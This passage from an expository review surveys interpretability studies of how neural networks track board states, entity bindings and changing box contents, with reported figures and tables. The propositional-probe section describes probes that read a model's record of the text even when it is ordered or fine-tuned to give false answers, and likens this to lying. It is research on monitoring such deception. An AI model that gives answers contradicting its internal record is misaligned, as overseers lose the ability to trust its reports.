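| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games passed the tests almost perfectly, and the most successful probing and editing experiments used this network. For this network, the tests support the tracking and use conditions, because different move sequences that lead to the same board should give the same predictions if those predictions depend on a state that varies with the board. But the tests measure only behaviour, so they cannot identify the state responsible.

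The network trained on championship games failed badly, perhaps partly because of the 1% threshold. Balogh and Jelasity point out that strong players' games provide little training signal for distinguishing illegal moves from legal but bad ones, so the network may give both a very low probability. The order of moves may also carry information about the players.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the championship network also often made illegal moves when it had to continue from unexpected ones. Vafa and colleagues had each network play games, sometimes replacing its move with a random legal one. When they replaced 1% of moves, only 66% of the championship network's games stayed legal throughout, and at 10%, only 5% did. The random-game network completed at least 97% of its games legally, even when they replaced half of its moves.

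Their results were more puzzling for a network trained on random drives through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. A linear probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time, and the network scored at least 0.99 on both measures of distinction. But its compression score was only 0.50, meaning that half the time it allowed different continuations after two routes to the same intersection with the same destination. So a state can meet the tracking condition even when the network's predictions also depend on the route, which the state leaves out.

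We should expect some failures of this kind because, as Balogh and Jelasity note, no learner can be sure of recovering exactly the valid sequences from examples alone, even for fairly simple languages. As a criterion for belief, coherence is a matter of degree, and the random-game network is highly coherent.

### Comparing chess boards by what they allow

In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the moves of real chess games, told it to write down the resulting position, and used continuations to evaluate the board it wrote. Counting correct squares can be misleading, because a board that is perfect except for a missing king has more than 98% of its squares right but is not a possible chess position.

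Harang and colleagues played four random legal moves from the board that GPT-4o had written and checked whether the same moves were legal from the true position. This gives a kind of precision. The reverse test, which plays moves from the true position and checks them on the written board, gives the matching recall.

They cut 10,000 games to lengths between 5 and 50 moves. Average precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. The score for four moves is the product of the scores for each one, so small errors add up quickly. If every move had the same chance *p* of being legal, then

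> *p*⁴ = 0.6 gives *p* ≈ 0.88, and *p*⁴ = 0.015 gives *p* ≈ 0.35

Even the longest games therefore left some agreement between the two boards, but GPT-4o's written positions had become unreliable.

This is evidence about the tracking condition, but only for a board that the model can report. Harang and colleagues acknowledge that a model might follow the position internally and still fail to write it in the required notation, and that the wording of the prompt can strongly affect the result. They had no access to GPT-4o's activations, so they could not compare the written board with an internal one. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, and we can infer little about their abilities from these scores.

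### New tasks about the board

Someone who knows the position in a game can use this knowledge for more than choosing a legal move. They can count the discs or say who holds the corners. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a method called an *inductive-bias probe* to test whether a network's training on one task leads it to use the underlying state when it learns others. Unlike an ordinary probe, this method does not read activations. It works as follows:

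1. Assign each board a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Fine-tune the network, meaning train it a little further, on 100 move sequences, each with the label of the board it leads to.
3. Record what the fine-tuned network predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.

If the network learns in terms of boards, it should predict the same label after C5, C6, D6 as after D6, C6, C5, because both sequences reach the same board. Its predictions for different boards should agree only by chance. One score measures whether the network treats the same board alike, and another measures whether it treats different boards differently. For both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The table shows results for a transformer and for Mamba, a newer design that does not use attention.

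| Network | Same board | Different boards |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no Othello training | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba, no Othello training | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba, trained on Othello | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Both trained networks chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. But training on Othello did not make the transformer more likely to treat identical boards alike, and it made the transformer worse at treating different boards differently. Vafa and colleagues concluded that these networks do not use the board as a basis for learning new tasks.

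The researchers suspected that the networks group boards by their legal moves. For the trained transformer, the different-boards score was 0.46 when two boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not. A network that groups boards this way would tend to confuse the boards after C5 and D6. When they fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

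There are good defenses of the claim that the transformer has a genuine board state. Random labels are awkward to learn for a network that records the board as separate facts about squares. If two boards differ by a single disc, most of the record is the same for both, so a network that has learned from only 100 examples will tend to give them the same label, which is scored as a failure to distinguish them. All the test sequences also came from ten-move openings that lead to one particular board, so they covered a narrow range of positions. But this does not explain why the transformer often gave different labels to two sequences that reached exactly the same board.

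Other results in the same paper support a stronger reply. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three questions with natural answers and compared the trained transformer with one that started from scratch.

| Question | From scratch | Trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more black or white discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
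| Does Black hold more of the edge squares? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning to predict moves helped with every question, and a great deal with the first. The legal moves alone would be a poor guide to which colour has more discs, so the trained transformer must contain more information about the board than the legal moves, in a form that further training can use.

The inductive-bias results are compatible with the editing experiments. The editing experiments show that the original network uses its record to predict moves. The inductive-bias tests fine-tune the network, which changes its weights, and measure how easily it learns something else. A network could meet the joint condition for its original task and still do badly on these tests. The test results matter more for stricter views of belief such as Stich's, which require more than a single use.

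### One sequence, two boards

In all these tests, the moves determine one correct board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato remove this assumption by training transformers on mixtures of standard Othello and a variant with different rules. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. If a player traps three discs, the middle one stays as it was, whereas standard rules flip all three. The same list of moves can therefore be legal in both games but lead to different boards.

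The network never receives a label for the game, so it has to infer which one is in progress. Because the training games consist of random legal moves, we can calculate what it should conclude. Suppose that the games start out equally likely, and a player makes a move that was one of four legal moves under standard rules and one of five under NoMidFlip. Random play would produce the move with probability 1/4 in the first case and 1/5 in the second, so the probability of standard Othello becomes

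> (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/5) = 5/9 ≈ 0.56

Unlike ordinary Othello, this task calls for degrees of belief. Linear probes could read the probability of each game with about 90% accuracy from the fifth layer on. When a move was legal only under standard rules, the probability of NoMidFlip fell as it should, most reliably in the fifth and sixth layers. This response weakened in longer games, so the network only partly met the updating condition.

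The estimate also affects the network's predictions. Chawla and colleagues traced it to a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers and edited that circuit in games that were still ambiguous. They measured the probability the network gave to moves that were legal in only one of the two games. Without an edit, 48% of that probability went to moves from standard Othello. Editing the circuit towards standard Othello raised this share to 68%, and editing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. The same kind of edit to a different attention component had no effect.

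The network appears to use the same board state for both games. Probes trained on one game could be used to edit the board in the other nearly as well as the matching probes. This supports the joint condition across different sets of rules. Neurons in the fourth layer add information about the difference between the games, almost entirely on squares where the two boards differ.

The network handled a less similar variant, DelFlank, differently. In DelFlank, players may place a disc next to any of their own, and trapped discs disappear. These rules allow so many games that a random DelFlank game almost never stays legal in standard Othello for more than about 12 moves, so a sequence that is still legal in both games by then is almost certainly standard Othello. On such sequences, the network had largely stopped computing the board under the less likely DelFlank rules. Probes read the standard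 board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only about 67%. Pushing the second layer towards DelFlank raised accuracy on the DelFlank board to 77%.

With NoMidFlip, both games can stay plausible for much longer, so it is less clear how the network should represent a disputed square. If the middle disc of a trapped line is "theirs" under one set of rules and "mine" under the other, a network that responded properly to the evidence would divide its confidence between the two. Probes could recover the NoMidFlip values of disputed squares, but their accuracy fell as the game went on.

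## Binding experiments in language models

The Othello and chess networks learned only from moves. Ordinary text can combine people, places and objects in any way, so nobody can list in advance all the facts that a language model trained on it might need to record. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) found early evidence that such models do record facts of this kind, and that editing these records changes what the model writes.

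### Beakers and text adventures

Li, Nye and Andreas studied BART and T5, two transformers pretrained on large collections of ordinary text. They fine-tuned both on texts from two simple domains. Alchemy texts state what several beakers contain, then give instructions to pour, drain or mix. TextWorld texts are transcripts of small adventure games in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. The researchers then used a linear probe to predict the final state of each beaker or object from the activations at the words that mention it. The table shows the percentage of entities (in TextWorld, also pairs of entities) for which the probe got every fact right.

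| Method | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Guess the most common final condition | 32.4 | 81.8 |

If we use the guess that nothing has changed as the floor in Garg's formula, the probe achieved only about a third of the possible improvement in Alchemy. It got every fact right in 14% of texts in Alchemy and 54% in TextWorld, where simple guessing was fully correct for at most 10%.

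BART and T5 process a text without an attention mask, so the activations at its opening words can reflect what happens later. In Alchemy, the probe decoded a beaker's final contents from the words that gave its initial contents. Decoding them from the description of a different beaker was barely more accurate than guessing.

The intervention used two texts that began with the same beakers. One ended by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. Li, Nye and Andreas took the activations for the first text and replaced the part that described the second beaker with the matching part from the other text. The combined activations, which no real text had produced, should represent both beakers as empty. With these activations, 75% of T5's next instructions were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 38% and 29% for the two unedited texts. For BART, the figure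 rose to 58%, from 20% and 16%.

*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) raises the usual objection to probes, that a model may not use the information they detect. The beaker experiment partly answers this, but Li, Nye and Andreas acknowledge that it leaves open whether a model's mistakes come from errors in its internal record of the beakers' contents. The 2022 work also found that models predicted both the text and the beakers' contents better when their training text also stated those contents. This suggests that the record models built without those statements was incomplete.

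### The binding problem

Copying a whole description carries over everything the model has recorded about a beaker, so it cannot show how a model keeps facts about different things apart. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this problem with very short texts. In one, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. When asked where Bob lives, the model should answer "Bangkok".

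Probes that find Alice, Bob, France and Thailand in the model's activations would find the same four things if Alice and Bob had swapped homes. To answer the question, the model also needs a *binding*, an internal link between each person and the right country.

Othello-GPT could represent the board with a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of a square and a condition. With 1,000 names and 200 countries, there would be 200,000 combinations, most of which would never have appeared in a model's training data. The model's weights may store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but they cannot supply the fact that Alice lives there, which is given only in the text.

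### Binding IDs

According to Feng and Steinhardt, the model gives each pair a tag, which they call a binding ID, and adds it to the activations of both members:

> activation at "Alice" = *f*(Alice) + *b*₁  activation at "France" = *g*(France) + *c*₁
>
> activation at "Bob" = *f*(Bob) + *b*₂  activation at "Thailand" = *g*(Thailand) + *c*₂

Here *f* and *g* are what the words contribute, and *b*₁ and *c*₁ are the two halves of one tag. To answer a question about Alice, the model looks for the country whose half of the tag matches hers.

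If this is right, we should be able to replace one member of a pair without breaking the pairing. Feng and Steinhardt call this property *factorisability*. Suppose another text begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. They replace the activation at "France" with the one at "Italy", which carries the same half-tag because it also belongs to the first pair in its text. In tests of this kind, the model bound the new country to Alice and left Bob's country unchanged. When they replaced the name as well, the model answered correctly about the new person and gave no clear answer about the old one. The information that decides the answer is therefore local to the words for the person and the country, not spread across the whole text.

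*Position independence* means that the model finds the country by its tag, wherever the country appears in the text. The models in these experiments process position within each attention step, so researchers can change an activation's apparent position without changing the activation itself. Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the two names until they had swapped places, and the answers hardly changed. When they moved the countries, whichever country appeared later became somewhat more likely as the answer, regardless of whom the question was about.

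This test concerns how the model uses a tag it has already assigned, not how it assigns one. Later work found that the tags largely record order, such as whether a pair came first or second.

Swapping the tags themselves is a more direct test. Feng and Steinhardt could not isolate *b*₁ or *b*₂, but they could estimate the difference between them. Over 500 texts, they averaged the activation at the second name minus the activation at the first. Because the names varied, their contributions cancelled out, which left

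> Δ = *b*₂ − *b*₁

They then added Δ to the activation at "Alice" and subtracted it from the activation at "Bob". If the account is right, the model should now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows the percentage of answers from LLaMA-30B, a 2023 language model, that still matched the original text.

| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
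| None | 99 | 100 |
| Swap the names' tags | 0 | 1 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0 | 3 |
| Swap both | 97 | 99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98 | 100 |

Swapping both sets of tags restores the original pairs, and the answers return to normal. We would not expect this if the edits simply damaged the activations.

The swapped pairs also support further reasoning. In a harder test, the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, then asks which colour Elizabeth likes. The model has to get from Elizabeth to France, then to Paris, then to tan. A larger version of LLaMA was right 73% to 79% of the time without an edit. After a swap, 24% to 28% of its answers fitted the original text, about what a complete switch would produce given its error rate without an edit. This is some evidence of what Stich called inferential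 promiscuity, because the edited link combined with facts from the model's training and from the question.

Tags also transfer between topics. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags in texts about three people and their countries, which reduced accuracy to chance, about 33%. Adding tags from texts about people and fruit raised it to 80%, compared with 88% for tags from other texts about countries. Tags from texts about coloured shapes raised it to 71%. The exact tag matters little, except that the model confused pairs whose tags lay close together.

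Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but not in every task. In a multiple-choice task, the activation at the end of an answer option already contained the option's letter, so connecting the option to its letter did not require a separate tag.

### Reading whole statements

A tag is useful to an outside observer only together with the words that carry it. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, combined the two to read complete statements from the activations of Tulu-2-13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Each text described two people's countries, occupations and favourite foods. The method has three steps:

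1. At each word, linear probes look for a name, country, occupation or food.
2. For each attribute, a *binding similarity* measures how well its tag matches the tag of each name.
3. The method attaches the attribute to the name with the highest similarity and outputs a statement, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

Feng and colleagues derived the binding similarity from the model's own answers. In texts about two people, they moved all the tags to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then shifted one name's activation by a small vector *x* and its country's by a vector *y*, and shifted the other pair in the opposite directions. Let *F*(*x*, *y*) be the average probability of the correct answer. It starts at 0.5 and rises only if *x* and *y* match in the way that two halves of a tag do. The second derivative

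> *H* = ∂²*F* / ∂*x* ∂*y*

shows which directions match. Of the 5,120 dimensions in each activation, the 50 most important for binding were enough. Swapping only this part of the activations between two people in a text also swapped their countries.

The researchers fitted the probes on sentences from simple templates and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They compared the decoded statements with the model's answers to questions about each fact. Each score below is the number of statements in both the output and the true list, divided by the number in either.

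| Text | Model's answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, with an order to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, with the same order | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, with the same order | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The instruction "Always answer the opposite" came before the text, so it could have affected how the model recorded everything that followed. It made the answers much less accurate but hardly changed the decoded statements. Fine-tuning the model to give wrong answers in Spanish damaged the model's record of the text more than the instruction did, though far less than it damaged the answers.

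People who lie also say things that differ from what they believe. The order to answer the opposite changes something like the model's goal but not its record of the world. This is half of the test for whether a state combines with different desires. The other half would be to swap the tags while the order is in force. If the model still uses its record to work out the opposite, its answers should change again.

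When a text gave a person a gender that went against the stereotype for their occupation, both the model's answers and the decoded bindings were less accurate than when the gender fitted the stereotype, though the bias was much smaller in the bindings. Feng and colleagues conclude that gender bias affects both how the model builds its record of the text and how it answers from that record. A functionalist might compare this with a person whose prejudice distorts what they take in as well as what they say.

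### How the model finds the answer

Matching tags explains how the model links Alice to her country, but not how this information reaches the end of the question, where the model produces the answer. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced how such information moves through Llama-7B. They used texts that listed the contents of seven boxes and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the".

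They found a circuit of 72 attention heads, the separate components that carry out attention within each layer. With every other head set to its average output, the model was still right 66% of the time, exactly as often as the whole model. Random sets of heads of the same size scored zero. The circuit works in four stages:

1. Where the text first mentions Box F, some heads collect information from that part of the sentence.
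2. Where the question mentions Box F, others look back at the earlier mention and work out the position of its object in the list.
3. At the last word, a third group picks up this position.
4. The remaining heads use it to find the object and copy it into the prediction.

By copying the heads' output from one text to another, Prakash and colleagues established that the middle stages pass on position. In the first text, a document is in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. In the second, a book is in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and the question is about Box C. When the heads' output from the second text was copied into the first, the model tended to say "cross", the third object in the first text. If the heads carried the answer itself, the model would have said "computer".

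Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy on the box task to 82%. The same 72 heads accounted for most of the improved models' performance, and the heads that fetch the object had become better at it.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) described the retrieval process in more detail and in larger models. They call the basic operation a *lookback*. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. It keeps one copy, the *address*, next to content that may be needed later, the *payload*. It moves the other, the *pointer*, to the place where the content is needed. Attention then matches the pointer with the address and retrieves the payload.

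Suppose a model reads that Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The model numbers the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. At the word "coffee", it stores the numbers for Carla and the cup as an address and the number for coffee as a payload. The question supplies pointers to Carla and the cup, which a lookback uses to retrieve "second drink". Another lookback uses this number as a pointer to retrieve the word "coffee".

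To test this, the researchers ran the model on a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the activation at the end of this story's question into the run on the original story. In Llama-3-70B, copying it from a layer after the 56th changed the answer to "tea", because the model had already fetched the word by then. Copying it from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At those layers the activation carried only a pointer to the first drink, which was beer in the original story.

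### More than one kind of tag

These experiments used short lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer ones and found that order alone cannot explain the answers. In one example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question asks what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question asks what Ann loves. They copied the activation at the last word of the second text into the first. The new answer depends on what information this activation carries.

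| Information in the copied activation | Predicted answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

All three kinds of information affected the answers in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. When the text contained 20 pairs, position decided the answer for pairs at the beginning and end of the list. For pairs in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers fell on pairs near the indicated position, which suggests that the position information was imprecise there. The name and the direct pointer were much more precise, and the models relied on them more in the middle of the list.

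A model needs the direct pointer because of the attention mask. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea, because tea comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore cannot search for a name whose activation contains "tea". It first has to retrieve a pointer to Tim from somewhere later in the text.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a simple model that combines the three signals, and it matched the language models' next-word predictions with 95% agreement. The earlier results still hold for texts about two or three people, where order is enough to distinguish the pairs.

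### What a character believes and what the model believes

The questions about Bob and Carla are about what a character believes. If the model represents that Carla believes the cup contains coffee, that representation is at most a belief about Carla. Someone watching a play can know that a character believes a letter is genuine while also knowing that it is forged. The character's belief is one of the things the viewer has beliefs about, as Carla's belief would be for a language model.

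To find a model's own view of the cup, we would have to ask it what the cup contains and look for the state that guides its answer. The right answer can differ from what a character believes only when the character is mistaken or uninformed. In the basic stories of Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, neither character sees what the other does, so the right answer to what Bob believes the cup contains is "unknown", although the cup contains coffee. But the model could answer correctly without representing beliefs. It could search for a drink with an address that matches both Bob and the cup, and answer "unknown" when it finds none. The model may only be using a record of who filled what.

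Other versions of the stories are harder to explain in this way, because they add a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so the model has to give Bob access to what Carla did. The researchers found another lookback, which connects the question to the sentence about who can see whom. When they copied activations at that sentence from a story in which Bob can see Carla, the answer changed from "unknown" to "coffee", but only in the early layers. Copying activations at the question worked only in later layers. In the layers between, they had to copy activations at both places, as we would expect if an address in one had to match a pointer in the other. This lookback probably fetches Carla's position in the order of characters, though the researchers could not be certain with only two characters.

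This is better evidence that the model represents how characters' knowledge differs. Representing Bob's belief does not mean that the model holds it, and the researchers warn against reading their results as evidence of conscious reasoning. Feng and Steinhardt write that a model "believes" a text when its answers fit the text, but they say this is only a convenient notation.

Even when a text plainly states that Alice lives in Paris, it is unclear whether the model believes it. A model can answer questions about a novel without taking the novel to be true. The experiments show that models record what the text describes, which could be closer to supposing something for the sake of a story than to believing it.

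### Bound pairs and the four conditions

The link between Alice and France is a match between activations at two different words, so the bound pair is not stored in one place. This is no obstacle for a functionalist, since the alignment of slots in Lewis's lock is also a relation between separate parts. Tags also give the record the systematic structure that Block noticed in beliefs about John and Mary, since the same names and tags can represent either pairing.

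For texts about two people, bound pairs largely meet the tracking condition. Feng and colleagues decoded all six statements correctly in 97% of the template texts. The figure fell to 55% for stories and 26% for Spanish stories, but many of these failures came from the probes for foods and occupations, not from the bindings. With three people, the binding similarity no longer clearly separated the second from the third.

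The updating condition is much harder to assess with static facts, because a new sentence about Carol gives the model a new pair to record but no reason to revise what it recorded about Alice. When a text does describe a change, models seem to leave the old bindings in place and work out the result only when a question requires it (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*; Oh and Demberg, 2026, *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*).

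The evidence for the use condition is as strong as any from Othello. Swapping two tags redirects nearly every answer, and the change carries through several steps of reasoning, while random edits of the same size have no effect. The edits also use fairly natural values. In a swap, "Alice" receives a tag that names ordinarily carry when they come second in a text, although "Alice" comes first.

Feng and colleagues found the binding directions through their effect on the model's answers, then used the same directions to read who lives where. This is the most important result for the joint condition because it shows that one state, under nearly the same decoding rule, both tracks the text and guides the answer. It covers only two of the three conditions that the state has to meet together, and the rule is unlikely to work unchanged for long lists. A rule that reads only the order of the pairs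 would often fail to predict which pair the model will pick from a long list, so the best candidate for the state that fills this role is a mixture of order, names and direct pointers.

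## Tracking state changes described in text

In the binding experiments, each person kept one country and each box kept one object, but most texts describe changes. If Alice moves from Paris to Rome halfway through a story, a reader's belief about where she lives should change at that point. Similarly, after every move in Othello-GPT, a new and mostly correct board can be read from its activations. In 2026, two teams looked for this kind of updated record in language models trained on ordinary text, and neither found good evidence of one.

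### The box task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed the test that both teams adapted. Each text gives the contents of seven boxes, describes up to 12 changes and ends with an unfinished sentence about one box. One item has five changes:

1. The glass moves from Box 6 to Box 4.
2. A gift goes into Box 5.
3. The guitar moves from Box 2 to Box 6.
4. Some milk goes into Box 4.
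5. The mirror and the sheet come out of Box 3.

| Box | Contents at the start | Contents at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | painting | painting |
| 1 | bell | bell |
| 2 | guitar | nothing |
| 3 | egg, mirror, sheet | egg |
| 4 | chemical | chemical, glass, milk |
| 5 | disk, wire | disk, wire, gift |
| 6 | glass, knife | knife, guitar |

The unfinished sentence is about Box 6, so the model should name the guitar and the knife. An answer counts as correct only if it lists exactly the right objects. Kim and Schuster asked about every box at the start and after each change, which makes 7 × 13 = 91 questions for a text with 12 changes.

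Kim and Schuster designed the box task so that no single word reveals what a box contains. They wanted to avoid the shortcuts they had found in the beaker experiments of Li, Nye and Andreas. In 87.6% of the beaker cases, the beaker either still had its original contents or had become empty, and a word such as "drain" is enough to show that a beaker is empty. The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases but only 3.1% of the others. The beaker intervention had a similar weakness, because the copied description always came from a text in which the beaker was drained. The intervention showed that the word "drain" had affected the beaker's representation, but not that the model had combined several changes.

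The models of the time did badly. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, mostly repeated the boxes' original contents. A GPT-3.5 model did better, and still gave the exact contents more than a quarter of the time after seven changes to the same box. The GPT-3.5 models had trained on computer code, where keeping track of variables matters. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) found that training on code helped other models too, in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*.

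Later work used more natural texts. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short stories in which people carry objects from place to place, then asked human participants and language models where one object ended up. A model with 410 million parameters did about as well as the human participants, and two models with about 70 billion parameters were almost always right. When people had to recall the place themselves, their accuracy fell from 87% for the simplest stories to 65% for the most complex ones they read. Finding one object may be easier than listing everything in a box. Neither test shows whether a model keeps a running record or works out the answer at the end.

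### Looking for a running record

Tang and colleagues used probes to distinguish these possibilities in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. They reworded the box task so that every sentence names the object before the box. They read the activations at the last word before the answer, which is "the" in "Box 1 contains the".

If the model keeps a running record of the whole world state, this activation might show where every object is. Tang and colleagues trained one linear probe for each of 100 objects to predict which box, if any, held that object. They also trained probes to predict only whether an object was in the box that the sentence asked about. They scored both kinds only on objects that the text mentioned, since the rest are never in any box.

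In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for the whole world state stayed below 0.3 accuracy (chance is about 0.12), while the probes for the queried box reached nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). Other probes easily identified which objects the text had mentioned, so the activation contained information about the objects, but that information was not organized by box. The overall result was the same in Llama-3.1-70B.

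The 0.9 figure makes the record of the queried box look better than it is. Most objects in a text are not in that box, so a probe can score well by usually predicting "no". The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were actually in it.

A model could also spread its record of the world state over the text, storing each box's current contents at the latest sentence about that box. Tang and colleagues therefore trained probes on the box numbers in the sentences that describe changes. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes found only 29% of the objects that were in the box at that point, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were correct. But this test covered only the last layer. In chess networks, edits to the board representation worked best in the middle layers and had almost no effect at the last one, so a record of the boxes could also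 have existed in CodeLlama's middle layers. The evidence against a record spread over the text is therefore weaker than the evidence against a complete summary at the end of the text.

The models' mistakes are another reason for caution, because a model that cannot do the task may have no accurate world state for a probe to detect. Even without the questions about empty boxes, CodeLlama-13B gave the exact contents at most 29% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B was right 26% to 56% of the time in the format used for probing, depending on the number of changes to the box. With two worked examples in the prompt, it was right 57% to 91% of the time, but it was not probed with those examples.

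A model might also process the relevant changes only after the question, in order, one layer after another. Suppose Box 1 starts with a peach, then receives a watch and then an apple. Early layers would represent the peach alone, later ones the peach and the watch, and the last ones all three objects. Tang and colleagues looked for this sequence in texts about which the models had answered correctly, and did not find it. The earlier contents appeared at about the same depth as the final contents but less clearly, as we would expect if the probes were detecting the final contents, which largely overlap with the earlier ones. The models seem to gather the relevant sentences all at once.

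### Removing an object

Gathering sentences works well when a change adds an object to a box. The models treat "Put the watch into Box 1" much like an opening statement that the watch is in Box 1, and they retrieve the watch with a circuit similar to the one for static facts. Removals are harder to track because the model has to leave out an object that the text has placed in the box.

Tang and colleagues found that the models tag the removed object, which makes them less likely to name it. This happened even when the text described removing the object from a box the question was not about. The object fell behind the other objects in the model's ranking of possible next words, compared with the same text without the removal.

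In "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could detect the removal both at the word "jar" and at the number "2". When Tang and colleagues erased this information at "jar" in CodeLlama's early layers, the model named the jar again. Erasing it at "2" made no difference. The attention mask prevents the activation at "jar" from reflecting the box number, which comes later, so it can mark the jar as removed but not as removed from Box 2. The more specific information is available at "2", but the model doesn't use it.

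The original box task could not reveal this flaw because it never has two objects of the same kind. Tang and colleagues predicted that the models would fail on texts where the difference matters. In one example, Box 0 contains a pill, and Box 3 contains a jar and another pill. After the pill is removed from Box 0, the model is asked about Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the pill in Box 3 in 56% of such texts, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27%.

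They also tried two other kinds of text, then tested whether erasing the tag at a single layer would bring the missing object back. The table gives results for the best layer.

| What the text does | Object wrongly left out (13B / 70B) | Errors repaired (13B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Removes an object from a box it was not in | 84% / 49% | 66% / 59% |
| Removes one of two identical objects | 56% / 27% | 73% / 74% |
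| Removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62% / 1% | 24% / 50% |

The repair worked least well for CodeLlama when the text described putting the object back, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two changes right. The larger model almost never made this mistake, so its 50% is based on only a few texts.

Some errors in the first row are reasonable. Someone who reads that the hat has come out of Box 0, when it was in Box 3, might assume that the writer meant Box 3. But in the case of the two pills, taking one pill out of Box 0 gives no reason to change one's mind about Box 3, so a model that does so fails the updating condition. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), errors that build up over a series of steps also come mainly from states that the current step should not change, where models either keep an earlier mistake or change something that was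 correct.

### Swapping two boxes

Oh and Demberg studied a change described without naming the objects that move. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the question is what R now contains. We can number the binding IDs of the three box-object pairs 0, 1 and 2.

Oh and Demberg compared two hypotheses. Under a *global state update*, the model records the new contents of the boxes as soon as it reads about the swap. Under *retrieval-conditioned rebinding*, it keeps the original pairs and redirects the search when the question comes. The swap then acts as a rule for replacing one ID with another:

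> ρ(0) = 1  ρ(1) = 0  ρ(2) = 2

To answer the question about Box R, the model starts with R's ID, which is 0, changes it to 1, and retrieves the object with that ID, the sock.

They traced how information travelled through the model by copying activations between texts that differed in a few words. Information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the end of the text. If the model had recorded new contents for Box R after the swap, this information would probably have passed through a later mention of the box. Copying the activation at the end of the swap sentence had a weak effect, and only for one box. Copying the activation at the colon just before the answer had a strong effect for all three boxes.

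The result at the colon is less informative than it looks, because any model must have nearly computed its answer by then, whatever method it used. The weak effect after the swap is better evidence against a global update, although this test could have missed a record spread over several words.

The next step was to find the attention heads responsible. The table compares each full model with its circuit alone and with the same number of randomly chosen heads. Guessing at random among the three objects would score 0.33.

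| Model | Full model | Circuit | Random heads | Heads in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 83 of 768 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 42 of 672 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 |

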